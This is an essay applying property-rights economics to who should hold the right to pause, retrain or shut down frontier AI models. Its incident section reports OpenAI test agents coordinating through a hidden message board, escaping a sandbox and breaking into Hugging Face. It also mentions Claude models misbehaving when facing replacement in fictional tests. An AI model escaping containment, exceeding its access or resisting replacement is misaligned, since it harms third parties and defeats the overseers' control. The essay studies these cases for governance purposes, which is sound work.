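# Who should decide to pause, retrain or shut down a frontier AI model? Residual control rights and their holders

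## What are residual control rights, and what do they cover in a frontier model?

Residual control rights are the rights to make any decision about an asset that no contract or law has settled in advance. The idea comes from property-rights economics, which studies what ownership means and why it matters who owns something. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart developed the concept from 1983 onwards, while trying to explain why one firm would buy another when it could sign a contract with it instead. Hart received the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for this line of work in 2016.

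The asset here is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. If such a model turns out to be dangerous in ways its developer did not expect, someone has to decide whether to pause it, retrain it or shut it down. Published safety policies and a few laws settle some of these decisions in advance. Whoever holds the residual control rights makes the others. It is an open question whether the holder should be a government, a private board or a trust with some features of both, and how far anyone could believe that the holder would act when needed.

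### Why contracts, laws and safety policies have gaps

A complete contract would set out what each party must do in every situation that could arise. Economists use the idea mainly as a benchmark, since no real contract is complete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists the reasons for this, drawing on several decades of work in law and economics. The paper is about the goals that designers write for AI systems, but the reasons apply at least as well to a statute or a company's safety policy.

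The simplest reason contracts are incomplete is that people fail to think of things. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Other events are foreseeable but too difficult to describe in a contract. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives the example of a power plant that is built next to a coal mine and needs pure coal for years to come. Coal can contain many impurities, so it is hard to define "pure" in advance. If ash turns out to be the impurity that matters ten years later, the contract may still allow the mine's owner to deliver coal with a high ash content.

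A harder problem arises when both parties can see what happened but cannot prove it to anyone else. Economists call a fact verifiable only if a court or another enforcer can establish it at reasonable cost. Suppose a developer's engineers and an outside evaluator both watch a model do something that alarms them, and they agree entirely about what they saw. A rule that depends on that behaviour will still be of little use if its wording lets them dispute whether the behaviour was "severe" or the target "well defended".

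Drafters also leave gaps on purpose, because they expect to know more later. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, labels most of its risk levels for loss of human control as exploratory and open to substantial change. That seems reasonable for a risk that few people understand well, but if the risk arises before OpenAI revises the levels, someone will have to fill the gap by judgement.

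### Control and profit

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the parties list, and residual rights, which cover everything else. They define owning an asset as holding the residual rights to it.

Their simplest example is a printing press. A publisher hires a printer to produce, say, 5,000 copies of a book. The book sells faster than expected, and the publisher wants another 2,000. If the contract doesn't cover a second run, the printer, who owns the press, decides whether to do it and can refuse even if the publisher offers more money.

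A right to profits is separate from a residual control right. Suppose that the printer's sister helped to pay for the press and receives half of what it earns. If the second run would bring in $4,000 after costs, she would receive $2,000, but she cannot order the run. A salaried manager whom the printer has put in charge of the shop can order it, but will earn nothing extra. Grossman and Hart likewise distinguish ownership from payment. When shoemaking moved from workers' homes into factories in the eighteenth century, a worker might earn a piece rate in both places, but the factory owner now owned the machines and so decided how they were used. Similarly, investors in an AI company can have large claims on the profits but few votes, while a body with no financial stake appoints directors.

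Ownership in this sense is never absolute. A lender may be able to block the sale of a machine held as collateral, and a government may take particular rights away from the owner. For example, a statute allowing a regulator to order a model's withdrawal would give the regulator that one decision and leave the rest with the owner.

The analogy between a press and an AI model is imperfect because the people affected by an AI model often can't bargain with its owner. The publisher and the printer can reopen their contract and bargain, and in the formal models of ownership they do so at no cost. Most of the people a dangerous AI model might harm have no contract with its developer, and an incident that unfolds over a weekend would leave them no time to negotiate one.

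### What the asset consists of

A frontier model is harder to locate than a coal mine, which is in one place, so it helps to separate four things a holder might need to control.

The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and whoever has a copy and enough computers can run it. They are the closest thing to the mine, except that copying them costs very little. *Deployment corrections*, a 2023 framework for responding to incidents, covers only models that people reach through an interface controlled by the developer or another upstream party, because restrictions on a model with public weights are largely unenforceable. A developer that has published its weights may still own them in law, but it has given up control over most of the decisions an owner would normally make.

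The second ingredient is computing power, which developers need in large amounts both to train a model and to run it for many users. They often rent it, so the owner of a data centre may be able to stop a model without having any right to the weights.

Running copies are a separate matter, since one set of weights can drive thousands of copies at once, each with its own task, tools and passwords. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how institutions halt systems in motion, Perez (2026) warns that stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere. For instance, ending one test does not stop another test that uses the same model.

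Nobody can own the staff's knowledge. Hart observes that buying the coal mine would not be worth much if its manager were indispensable, because she could demand a huge raise for carrying out the new owner's orders. The same seems likely for a model. A court or ministry could take possession of the weights and still depend on the developer's engineers to retrain them, or even to say which copies exist.

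### Pausing, retraining and shutting down

A pause temporarily halts training, release or operation and leaves the model intact. Retraining changes the weights or the safeguards around them so that the model behaves differently. A shutdown is the lasting withdrawal of a model, after which the developer stores or deletes the weights. The three decisions require different things of the holder and can fail in different ways.

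| | Pause | Retraining | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the holder must control | The computers that train or run the model, and access to it | The weights, computing power, and staff who understand the model | Every copy of the weights, including versions derived from them |
| How reversible it is | Almost fully: work resumes from the same weights, but the lost time is gone | Reversible if the developer kept the earlier version | Reversible if the weights are in storage, permanent after deletion |
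| Who bears the cost | The developer, through idle computers and delayed research; users, if the model was on the market | The developer, which pays for the work; users, who must adapt to changed behaviour | Users, who must move to another model; researchers, who lose a subject of study; the developer, which loses income |
| What a mistaken use destroys | Time, and perhaps a lead over competitors | Useful abilities, and evidence of the original fault if no earlier version survives | Services that others built on the model; after deletion, the model itself |

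In practice, these decisions can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, withdrew Claude Fable 5 from all users in June 2026 after a US export-control order. According to Perez, the company then trained a filter to block a known way of bypassing the model's safeguards and restored worldwide access on July 1. By the definitions used here, that was a pause followed by retraining, though to a user on June 13 it would have looked just like a shutdown.

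The table lists the losses from stopping a model. Failing to stop it can harm people the table leaves out, such as the owner of a computer system that the model breaks into. A holder who bears only the losses from stopping would probably stop the model too rarely.

A developer can shut down a model without destroying it. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of models it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic still retires models, because the cost and complexity of keeping them available grow roughly in line with their number. Claude Opus 3, which it withdrew on January 5, 2026, was the first to go through its full retirement process.

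Anthropic gave four reasons for the policy. Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had also behaved badly when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, and Anthropic hoped that retiring models more gently would make this less likely. Its most speculative reason was that models might have morally relevant experiences or preferences.

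Storing a model's weights makes shutdown, the most drastic of the three decisions, reversible, so a mistaken shutdown does much less harm. But stored weights can still be stolen, or used by later managers with different views. Anthropic's promise to store weights makes no exception for a model withdrawn because it is dangerous. It also does not settle who may bring a retired model back or what happens to the weights if the company fails. These are residual decisions in the strict sense, and they arise from the promise even though it was meant to remove a residual decision.

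### Specified triggers and residual decisions

Some decisions to stop are not residual, or at least are not meant to be, because the developer has already published a threshold and the action that will follow when a model reaches it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, classes a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if, using tools but without human intervention, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI says it would then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

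This is a specified trigger, because the condition and the consequence are both written down. Someone still has to decide whether the condition has been met. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes deciding whether the condition has been met as partly a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence. A residual decision has no threshold or prescribed response, so whoever is in charge must work out both whether to act and what to do. The distinction is less sharp than it looks, because a vague trigger leaves much of the decision to the person who interprets it.

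### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Events in the summer of 2026 tested both kinds of decision. OpenAI was measuring how well its models, including an internal research prototype it did not intend to release, could carry out cyberattacks. It ran the tests in an environment meant to be closed off from the internet and disabled some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities. Copies of the models, working as agents, found a way to exchange messages through a message board, got out onto the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to an outside investigation that Perez cites.

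OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the decisions as well as the attack. By mid-May, during training, agents had begun leaving one another messages. Late that month an internal team noticed some of this activity, along with unauthorized internet access. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and the improvised message board, and the people on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

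On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and added protections. The tests resumed on July 7. Agents reached the internet again the next day, and the main intrusion at Hugging Face took place between July 11 and July 13.

Hugging Face detected the attack without knowing where it came from and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI connected it to its own models only on July 20, but then acted fairly quickly. It stopped the test and reported by July 23 that it had shut down all work with that family of models and locked the weights. On July 25 it ended all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it, although on July 29 staff found one more version still running. OpenAI moved the weights into restricted storage, so in this case too the models were halted but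 not deleted.

This was partly a failure of detection. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN-mandated scientific panel's account that engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. But the alert of June 27 did reach people who could have acted on it. They correctly identified the test and the message board, and judged that the run could continue. A week later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of the message board. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that, across the AI industry, different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. A similar division seems to have existed within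 a single company.

The public depends largely on OpenAI's own account of the decisions to let the run continue in June and to restart the tests in July. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The two decisions came before that window or at its very edge.

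Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, asked several outside experts whether the incident met the published trigger, and most thought that it did or appeared to. OpenAI did not answer the question directly and pointed to its continuing review. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, believed that the models met the trigger on a plain reading, but conceded that the words "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. The case illustrates the problem of verifiability, because everyone could see the facts by then but it was much harder to establish whether they satisfied the wording.

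The trigger became relevant two weeks later, for a different model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model then in development. On August 18 it reported a two-week pause in one stage of training for its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run remained on hold. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) presents the pause as time the company chose to take to meet higher standards, and does not describe it as the halt that its framework prescribes. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting that framework. A company that may revise its own trigger keeps considerable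 residual control even over decisions it has nominally settled.

The other decisions of that summer had no comparable threshold. Someone had to judge whether ambiguous evidence justified stopping a test, when it was safe to restart, how much of a model family to switch off and whom to warn. OpenAI had an incident response plan, but its published framework describes the plan only in general terms. That framework also covers models in internal use only "in some cases". The company's own remedies are the clearest sign of what was missing, because it now intends to "clarify decision rights" over pausing or terminating activity, isolating systems, notifying affected parties and approving a restart.

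OpenAI has already narrowed one of these gaps. Under the rules it announced in August, its monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. If this rule had applied to the June 27 alert, those who wanted to continue would have had to show that the alarm was false. The rule is sensible, but it covers the kind of event that has already happened. The next event may not set off that alarm, and someone would then have to decide without a rule again.

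A government could hold residual control rights over a frontier model through legislation and use them against the company's wishes. Today a private board holds most of these rights by default, because the directors control the company that owns the weights. A hybrid trust would have power over the board, but investors would not choose its members. It would follow the pattern of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects and removes a majority of that company's directors.

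## What does property-rights theory say about who should hold them?

The standard theory says that control should go to the party whose earlier effort matters most and would suffer most without that control. Grossman and Hart derived this result for two firms, and later papers extended it to employees, governments and charities. The theory assumes that everyone affected by the decision takes part in the bargaining. Applied directly to a frontier model, it favours the developer, but the result can reverse when some of those affected do not take part.

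### How ownership affects earlier investment

The Grossman-Hart model has two dates. At the first, two managers sign a contract, and each then makes an investment that is worth more inside their relationship than outside it. The contract cannot specify these investments, because they are too complex to describe or consist of effort that no court could measure. It also leaves open later decisions about the assets.

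By the second date, the unforeseen event has happened and the relevant decisions are clear. In the coal mine and power plant example, everyone now knows that ash is the problem, so the managers can write a new contract about where to dig or how to adapt the boiler. Grossman and Hart assume that the managers have the same information, renegotiate at no cost, and split the gain equally. The managers therefore reach the most valuable decision available to them, whoever owns the mine.

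Ownership matters because the owner would decide alone if the talks failed, which gives the owner a better fallback and so a larger share of the gains. Each manager foresees this when choosing how much to invest. In the equations, the efficient outcome and the fallback each carry half the weight in a manager's incentive to invest, even though the fallback never occurs.

If one manager controls both firms, that manager tends to invest too much and the other too little. Separate ownership gives both managers a moderate incentive to invest. Control by one manager is therefore best when that manager's investment matters much more than the other's. If a decision hardly affects one party, the other should have the right to make it.

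Grossman and Hart point out that a firm that buys another cannot enforceably promise to leave the acquired firm's manager alone except when intervention would clearly help, because the two sides could not list in advance which interventions the promise would allow. The buyer therefore cannot use such a promise to avoid the drawbacks of a takeover. A government with the right to stop a model would have the same trouble promising a developer that it would use the right only for safety.

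"The Costs and Benefits of Ownership" tests the theory against the American insurance industry, where the main asset is the list of clients. Whoever owns the list can approach the clients when their policies end. An agent's service affects renewal more for home or car insurance than for life insurance, so the theory predicts that agents will own more of the lists in home and car insurance. Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65 percent of premiums in property and casualty insurance, and about 12 percent in life insurance. These figures fit the prediction, but they come from one industry, and rights to stop AI models are too new for a similar test.

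### A worked example

Suppose a developer and a safety body, such as a government institute or a trust, work on the same model. The developer can spend 7 on making the model more capable, which will be worth 12 to the two of them together. The safety body can spend 6 on investigating how the model behaves, which will be worth 10 to the two of them because the findings prevent expensive failures. These figures are illustrative. The two returns are independent, and no contract can cover either investment.

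One party holds the residual right to decide whether and how the model runs. The other needs the holder's consent to put its work to use, so it gets nothing if the talks fail and half its return if they succeed. Half is 6 for the developer or 5 for the safety body, and neither amount covers the cost of investing, so the party without the right does not invest.

The party that holds the right is in a better position. If the developer holds it, the developer could realise 10 of the 12 alone. An agreement adds the other 2, which the parties split equally, so the developer receives 11 and invests. If the safety body held the right instead, it could realise 8 of its 10 alone and would receive 9 after bargaining, so it would also invest.

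Now suppose that the investigation also spares outsiders harm worth 3.

| Who holds the right | Who invests | Developer's net gain | Safety body's net gain | Total for the two | Total including outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Safety body | Safety body | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Both, each with a veto | Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either, if a contract could require both investments | Both | Depends on the price they agree | Depends on the price they agree | 9 | 12 |

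Developer control is better for the two parties by 1, but safety-body control is better for society by 2. The difference is a loss of 3 to outsiders, which neither party has any reason to count. Even if the safety body started with the right, it would sell it to the developer, because holding it is worth 3 to the developer and only 2 to the safety body. A price of 2.5 would leave both of them better off and society worse off.

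The ranking reverses if the avoided harm exceeds 1, or at a lower threshold if the capability work itself puts outsiders at risk. Different numbers could give the opposite result, but the example shows that the two parties' own willingness to pay for control is poor evidence of who ought to have it.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, reach a similar conclusion about whether a user may let an AI agent operate the user's account on a digital platform. If the platform can refuse, users and agent developers invest too little, because the platform could shut them out afterwards. A protected right for users eases that problem, but agent developers still spend too little on safety, since part of the harm falls on the platform and on third parties. Zhang and Xu prefer certification, which protects an agent's access only while the agent meets a standard. Their simulations illustrate the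 argument with chosen values and do not measure any actual dispute.

### Indispensable partners and multiple vetoes

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, allow for many people working with the same asset and define ownership more narrowly, as the right to exclude others from using it. Control of a model's weights gives a developer something close to this right.

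Their main example is a luxury yacht. A chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to one tycoon and nothing to anyone else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs agreement from both the skipper and the tycoon. A three-way split would give the chef 80, which does not cover the cost. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef shares only with the tycoon, because another skipper would do just as well. The chef's share is then 120, so the chef learns the cuisine.

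The chef would also invest as owner of the yacht. But suppose the skipper, too, can spend 100 on a skill worth another 240 to the tycoon. If either of them owned the yacht, the other would not invest. Both will invest only if the tycoon owns it, although the tycoon invests nothing. The tycoon should own the yacht because neither skill has any value without the tycoon.

Hart and Moore derive several rules from a general version of this model. A party who is indispensable to an asset, or who is the only investor, should own it. Assets that are useless without each other should have the same owner. No more than one person should have a veto over an asset, because each additional person whose consent is needed takes a share of the return and weakens the incentive to invest.

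Applied mechanically, these rules strongly favour the developer. Its staff are nearly indispensable, and model weights are worth little without computers to run them, so they imply that the developer should own both the weights and the computers and that nobody else should have a veto.

However, the rules apply only when people would otherwise invest too little. Hart and Moore acknowledge that if people would otherwise invest too much, splitting up complementary assets and making agreement harder can be desirable. Capability research may well attract too much investment when outsiders bear part of the risk, and a second veto would then usefully slow it. But the same veto could discourage safety research, as the third row of the table shows, so it matters a great deal which activities a veto covers.

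The theory also gives a reason to choose a holder who is not indispensable. People choose what to learn as well as how much. Those who work under an indispensable owner lean towards skills that would be useful to that owner even without anyone else, while those under an easily replaced owner have more reason to choose skills that suit the whole group. By the same reasoning, engineers who expected to answer to an outside holder might learn more of what makes a model easy to inspect. This is speculative, but it counts against letting expertise alone settle who has control.

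### The public is not at the table

So far, control has affected only the investments. In both papers, the parties always bargain their way to the best joint decision afterwards, and the control right determines only who pays whom. Hart and Moore call this a very strong assumption. It is also the least realistic one when the decision is whether to stop a dangerous model, because most of the people at risk take no part in the bargaining.

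Suppose a model starts to behave alarmingly. Keeping it running is worth 8 to the developer. Stopping it is worth 3 to the safety body, because an accident would cause it some embarrassment. Outsiders can expect to lose 9 if the model keeps running.

If the developer, the safety body and outsiders could all bargain, they would agree to stop the model no matter who held the right. Stopping is worth 12 to the safety body and outsiders together, so they could pay a developer with the right more than the 8 it would give up. If the outsiders can't take part in the bargaining, a developer that holds the right continues.

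Giving the right to the safety body does not necessarily change this. If the body cares only about its own 3 and can accept payment, the developer can offer it 5 to keep the model running. In practice, the developer might offer access, funding or future jobs. The bargain is efficient for the two parties but harms everyone else.

The outcome changes if the safety body counts the outsiders' loss of 9 as its own. It would then need at least 12 to let the model continue, and the developer would offer at most 8. The outcome also changes if the law bars the safety body from accepting anything in return, because it then gains nothing by letting the model run. Who holds the right therefore affects the decision to stop, as well as the earlier investments, if the holder either counts the harm to outsiders or cannot sell its consent.

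Banning payment has a drawback, because a holder who loses nothing by stopping the model will stop it too often. If outsiders stood to lose only 2, continuing would be worth 8 against a total loss of 5, but a safety body that could not accept payment would stop the model anyway.

Grossman and Hart similarly allow in their conclusion that if anything prevents renegotiation, control changes the size of the gains as well as their division. They were thinking of transaction costs and differences in information between the two firms, but the absence of outsiders from the renegotiation has the same effect.

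### Government or private ownership

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) asks when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a private contractor. Its main case is prisons. A prison manager can work on improving quality or on cutting costs, which lowers quality in ways that no contract rules out.

A private contractor who controls the prison can cut costs without asking anyone, but must negotiate with the government to be paid for better quality. A public manager needs the government's approval for either change. The government can also replace the manager and keep part of the benefit of the manager's ideas. The share it cannot obtain without that manager is λ, a number between 0 and 1.

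Let c(e) be the saving from an amount e of cost-cutting effort, b(e) the quality lost as a result, and β(i) the value of an amount i of effort on quality. A prime marks the gain or loss from one more unit of effort. Each unit costs 1, so effort continues until one more unit brings in exactly 1.

| | Cost cutting continues until | Work on quality continues until |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
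| Private control | c′(e) = 1 | β′(i)/2 = 1 |
| Government control | λ[c′(e) − b′(e)]/2 = 1 | λβ′(i)/2 = 1 |

The private contractor ignores the loss of quality and so cuts costs too far. The public manager puts too little effort into everything. Suppose a change saves 10, destroys quality worth 8 and takes effort worth 4. A private contractor makes the change and gains 6, while society loses 2. A public manager doesn't make the change, because the saving minus the lost quality is 2, and the manager would receive at most half of that, which is less than the effort is worth.

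A second change improves quality by 10 and also takes effort worth 4. The contractor receives half the gain, or 5, so he makes the change. A public manager with a λ of one half would receive only 2.5, so he would not. Private control then produces a total of 4, and government control produces nothing. But if λ is 1, the public manager also makes the change, and government control produces 6. Which form of control is better therefore depends on whether public employees have enough incentive to innovate.

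The paper's general results follow the same pattern. Private control is better if cutting costs does little damage to quality, or if there is little scope for cutting costs and government employees have weak incentives. Government control is better if the damage nearly cancels the savings and either quality improvements are unimportant or government employees have incentives about as strong as a contractor's.

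A frontier developer's equivalent of cost cutting might be shortening a safety investigation to release a model sooner. The potential damage is large and difficult to specify in a contract, which favours government control. The other condition is more doubtful, because new safety methods are plainly important and it is not obvious that a ministry could motivate people to invent them as well as a developer can. Shleifer (1998) argues in *State versus Private Ownership* that private ownership is generally better where incentives to innovate must be strong, and that contracts and regulation can take care of many social goals. Those tools help less with the residual decisions at issue here, which are the ones not specified in advance.

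It is also unclear why public employees' incentives are weak. Hart and colleagues assume that governments can replace their managers more easily. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* instead traces the weakness to the managers' lack of control rights, which leads to softer limits on their budgets. If that is right, greater job security alone would not fix the weak incentives.

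Their main model also assumes a government that acts for society. When they relax this assumption, corruption leads to too much privatisation, because a private firm that expects to profit from a contract can pay a larger bribe than a public manager without job security. Patronage favours keeping services public, since politicians can use public bodies to reward supporters. Competition between private suppliers can improve quality, but only if customers can judge it. Customers of an AI company may notice unreliable answers but have much less reason to notice or care about a risk to strangers.

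The comparison concerns who runs the whole service, so it applies imperfectly to a right to stop a model. A government could take that right alone and leave the developer in charge of research, pricing and staff. This would presumably harm innovation less than full public ownership, although a developer that feared the government would use the right arbitrarily would still invest less.

### The party that values the benefits most

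Unlike prisons in the previous model, safety may matter directly to several of the parties. If an AI model does not cause a disaster, everybody benefits, including people who did nothing to prevent one. Economists call such a benefit a public good.

*Government Versus Private Ownership of Public Goods* (Besley and Ghatak, 2001) shows that this changes the standard result. Its example is a school that a government can improve at a cost of 2. The improvement is worth 1 to the government and 5 to a charity that cares about the pupils but cannot improve the school.

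If the government owns the school and has already made the improvement, it will complete the project even without a deal, because doing so is still worth 1 to it. The charity then gets its 5 without contributing, so it has no reason to pay. The government foresees this and does not invest, because the improvement would cost it 2. If the charity owns the school, it cannot complete the project without the government's help, so both would get nothing if the talks failed. They therefore split the total of 6 equally. The government invests because it receives 3 and spends 2, a gain of 1.

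The charity should therefore own the school even though the government is the only investor. More generally, Besley and Ghatak find that ownership should go to the party that values the benefits most, regardless of who has the better technology or makes the more important investment. This weakens the argument that developers should hold the right to stop frontier models because they understand them best. A trust or public agency that cared more about preventing harm could be a better holder, and the developer might do more safety work as a result.

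This conclusion holds only if part of the value of each party's investment depends on that party's continued involvement, and if the owner cannot hand the project back when the talks fail. If the charity could return the school, it would do so and wait for the government to finish the job, and the government would again refuse to invest. A safety body that could quietly pass its right back to the developer would have the same weakness.

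This result requires both parties to care about the outcome. If one is a commercial firm that gets no direct value from the project and would not finish it alone, the firm should own the project when its investment is important enough. Otherwise, the party that cares should own it. The result also weakens if part of the benefit is private. A frontier model brings in revenue as well as risk, and the older argument for ownership by the investor still applies to the revenue.

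Disagreement about what counts as a good outcome can also overturn the result. Besley and Ghatak mention a religious charity and a secular government that both want good schools but would run them differently. The owner can shape the project to suit itself, which makes the other party less willing to invest. Similarly, a government might value a safe model very highly but also want it to serve military or political purposes, and a developer's staff might then be reluctant to help.

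They also find that joint ownership can be best when the party that cares less makes the more important investment. The party that cares more has too strong a bargaining position whichever party is the sole owner, and a mutual veto removes that advantage. This result is a partial exception to Hart and Moore's rule against multiple vetoes.

Halonen-Akatwijuka (2010), in *Nature of Human Capital, Technology and Ownership of Public Goods*, allows the parties to be indispensable and finds that who should own the good then depends on technology and the nature of their skills, as well as on how much they value it. This qualification seems important for retraining, which nobody can do well without engineers who know the model, but less important for a pause.

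What is best for the two parties may not be best for society. A government may undervalue the benefits to some groups, and an overzealous charity may push for too much of the good. A safety trust could likewise push for too much caution if its trustees value caution more than the public does.

### Could a clever contract replace ownership?

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a more basic objection in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999). In property-rights models, the parties cannot describe future events, but they can predict what their investments will be worth well enough to decide how much to invest. Maskin and Tirole showed that this knowledge may be all the parties need. The parties can agree in advance on a procedure for reporting values to each other after the event, with penalties that make it in each party's interest to report honestly, and fill in the physical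 details once the event has happened.

A simplified scheme extends the worked example. The developer holds the right, and the safety body carries out an investigation whose findings will be worth 10 to the developer if it is done properly and nothing otherwise. The developer then states what the findings are worth and pays that amount. If the developer says they are worth nothing and the safety body disputes this, the developer pays a fine of 20 and can then buy the findings for 5.

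If the developer buys, it shows that the findings were valuable, and the safety body keeps the fine. If the developer refuses, the challenge was wrong, so the safety body also pays 20 and both fines go to a third party. Lying about valuable findings would cost the developer 15 overall, while telling the truth would cost it nothing. The safety body can therefore expect its full 10 and will invest. The developer, which holds the right, invests anyway. Together they gain 9. A corresponding scheme would produce the same total if the safety body held the right, so it would no longer matter which of them held it.

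Maskin and Tirole argue that foresight about values lets parties do without a full list of possible situations. Grossman and Hart had partly anticipated this argument, suggesting that a manager might know the likely value of an investment without being able to write down the right action for every situation. Hart and Moore likewise saw no contradiction in combining good foresight with contracts that leave gaps, and doubted that elaborate reporting schemes would help much if a party could later threaten not to trade. These remarks do not refute Maskin and Tirole's argument, because it does not depend on the parties having a full list.

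One reply is that the parties would renegotiate. After a failed challenge, both would rather cancel the fines than pay 40 to an outsider, and if they can always do so, the threat loses much of its force. Hart and Moore developed this argument in 1999. In *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008), they instead changed the theory's foundations, proposing that people treat a contract as a standard for what they are entitled to. Those who feel they got less will do the minimum the contract requires, in ways a court cannot detect. Compared with a rigid contract, a flexible one makes it easier for the parties to adapt but gives them more to feel aggrieved about.

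On this view, the form of a contract matters even when there are no unenforceable investments, and a procedure full of accusations and fines would probably damage the relationship it was meant to support. The reply is plausible for engineers and inspectors who have to work together, but it rests on a claim about psychology and does not show that Maskin and Tirole made a mistake.

The dispute matters less for frontier models than it might seem. A reporting scheme requires both sides to know how much the findings are worth, and nobody can put a reliable figure on a disaster that may never happen. A small trust could not pay fines large enough to matter to a developer. Even a perfect contract between a developer and a safety body would reflect only their own interests, so in the earlier stopping example they would agree in advance to keep the model running.

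### How well the assumptions fit a frontier developer

Of the theory's assumptions, the one that fits frontier AI best is that contracts are incomplete. Developers and evaluators make investments that no court could measure, and in 2026 OpenAI was uncertain who should stop its tests even though it already had detailed policies.

In the standard economic models, each party can see what the other has done. This fits frontier AI badly, because a developer usually knows far more about its model than any outside holder of control rights. The developer may also have reasons to keep quiet. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a party who privately knows about a gap in a contract may not mention it, because that would reveal information that reduces the contract's value to that party. An outside body with the right to stop a model may therefore not learn of a reason to use that right, and its formal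 authority would then have little effect.

Grossman and Hart also assume that owners can always find a subordinate to carry out their decisions. This assumption is reasonable for a pause, which many people with access to the computers could carry out, but much less reasonable for retraining.

Hart and Moore leave out limits on wealth, so in their model any party can buy the rights that it would use best. In practice, a trust or public institute cannot outbid a frontier developer. Giving a safety body wide powers could also make a developer's capital more expensive, because, as Grossman and Hart observe, investors may withhold funds if they have no control over how a manager uses them. Whether that is good or bad depends on how much of the capital would have gone into research that endangers outsiders.

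The last assumption is that the parties can enforce whatever division of control they agree on. Hart and Moore explicitly rule out secret transfers of an asset. That simplification is harmless for a yacht, but a holder of model weights who can exclude people from the known copies may have no control over a copy that nobody has reported.

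## What would make a holder's threat to stop a model believable?

A developer will believe a threat to stop its model only if it expects the holder to carry it out. That depends on what the holder would gain or lose by acting when the time comes, what it knows, and what it can physically do. The bargaining models of ownership mostly leave out this problem, because in them the parties always end up agreeing on the best joint decision.

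### When a pause is worth its cost

A simple rule describes the holder's choice. It pauses when

p × L × r > c

where p is the chance of a disaster, L is the part of the loss that the holder bears, r is the share of the risk that a pause removes, and c is the holder's own cost of pausing.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion, an expected loss of $100 billion. A pause would halve the risk but cost $20 billion in idle computers, delayed research and lost sales. Society should want the pause because it would reduce the expected loss by $50 billion, which is more than the pause would cost.

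A firm worth $1.75 trillion, facing the same decision with the same information, would carry on. Its shareholders can lose no more than their shares, however large the disaster, so to them the pause is worth half of 1 percent of $1.75 trillion, or $8.75 billion. The firm could make this choice without anyone there being reckless or wrong about the risk.

The threat is even less believable if rivals continue with similar models, because a pause by one firm might then remove only a tenth of the total risk. Society's gain from the pause would fall to $10 billion, so even a holder that counted every loss would let the model run.

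| Loss the holder counts | Share of risk the pause removes | Value of the pause | Worth $20 billion? | Chance of disaster at which it would be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | Half | $50 billion | Yes | 0.4% |
| The firm's own value | Half | $8.75 billion | No | 2.3% |
| All of it | A tenth | $10 billion | No | 2% |
| The firm's own value | A tenth | $1.75 billion | No | 11.4% |

The last column matters because nobody can measure the chance of disaster well. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Two honest bodies that put the risk at 0.3 and 0.5 percent would make opposite decisions in the first row. A holder that would rather not pause can choose an estimate just below its threshold that would be very hard to prove wrong. A promise to pause "if the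 risk is high enough" therefore commits the holder to little.

Fines do not easily align the firm's incentives with society's. A fine due after the disaster adds no deterrent, since the firm will already have lost everything. A charge for continuing, due whether or not anything goes wrong, would lead the firm to pause if it exceeded $11.25 billion, the difference between the cost of the pause and its value to the firm. But someone would have to establish that the firm should have paused, and the facts may not be verifiable.

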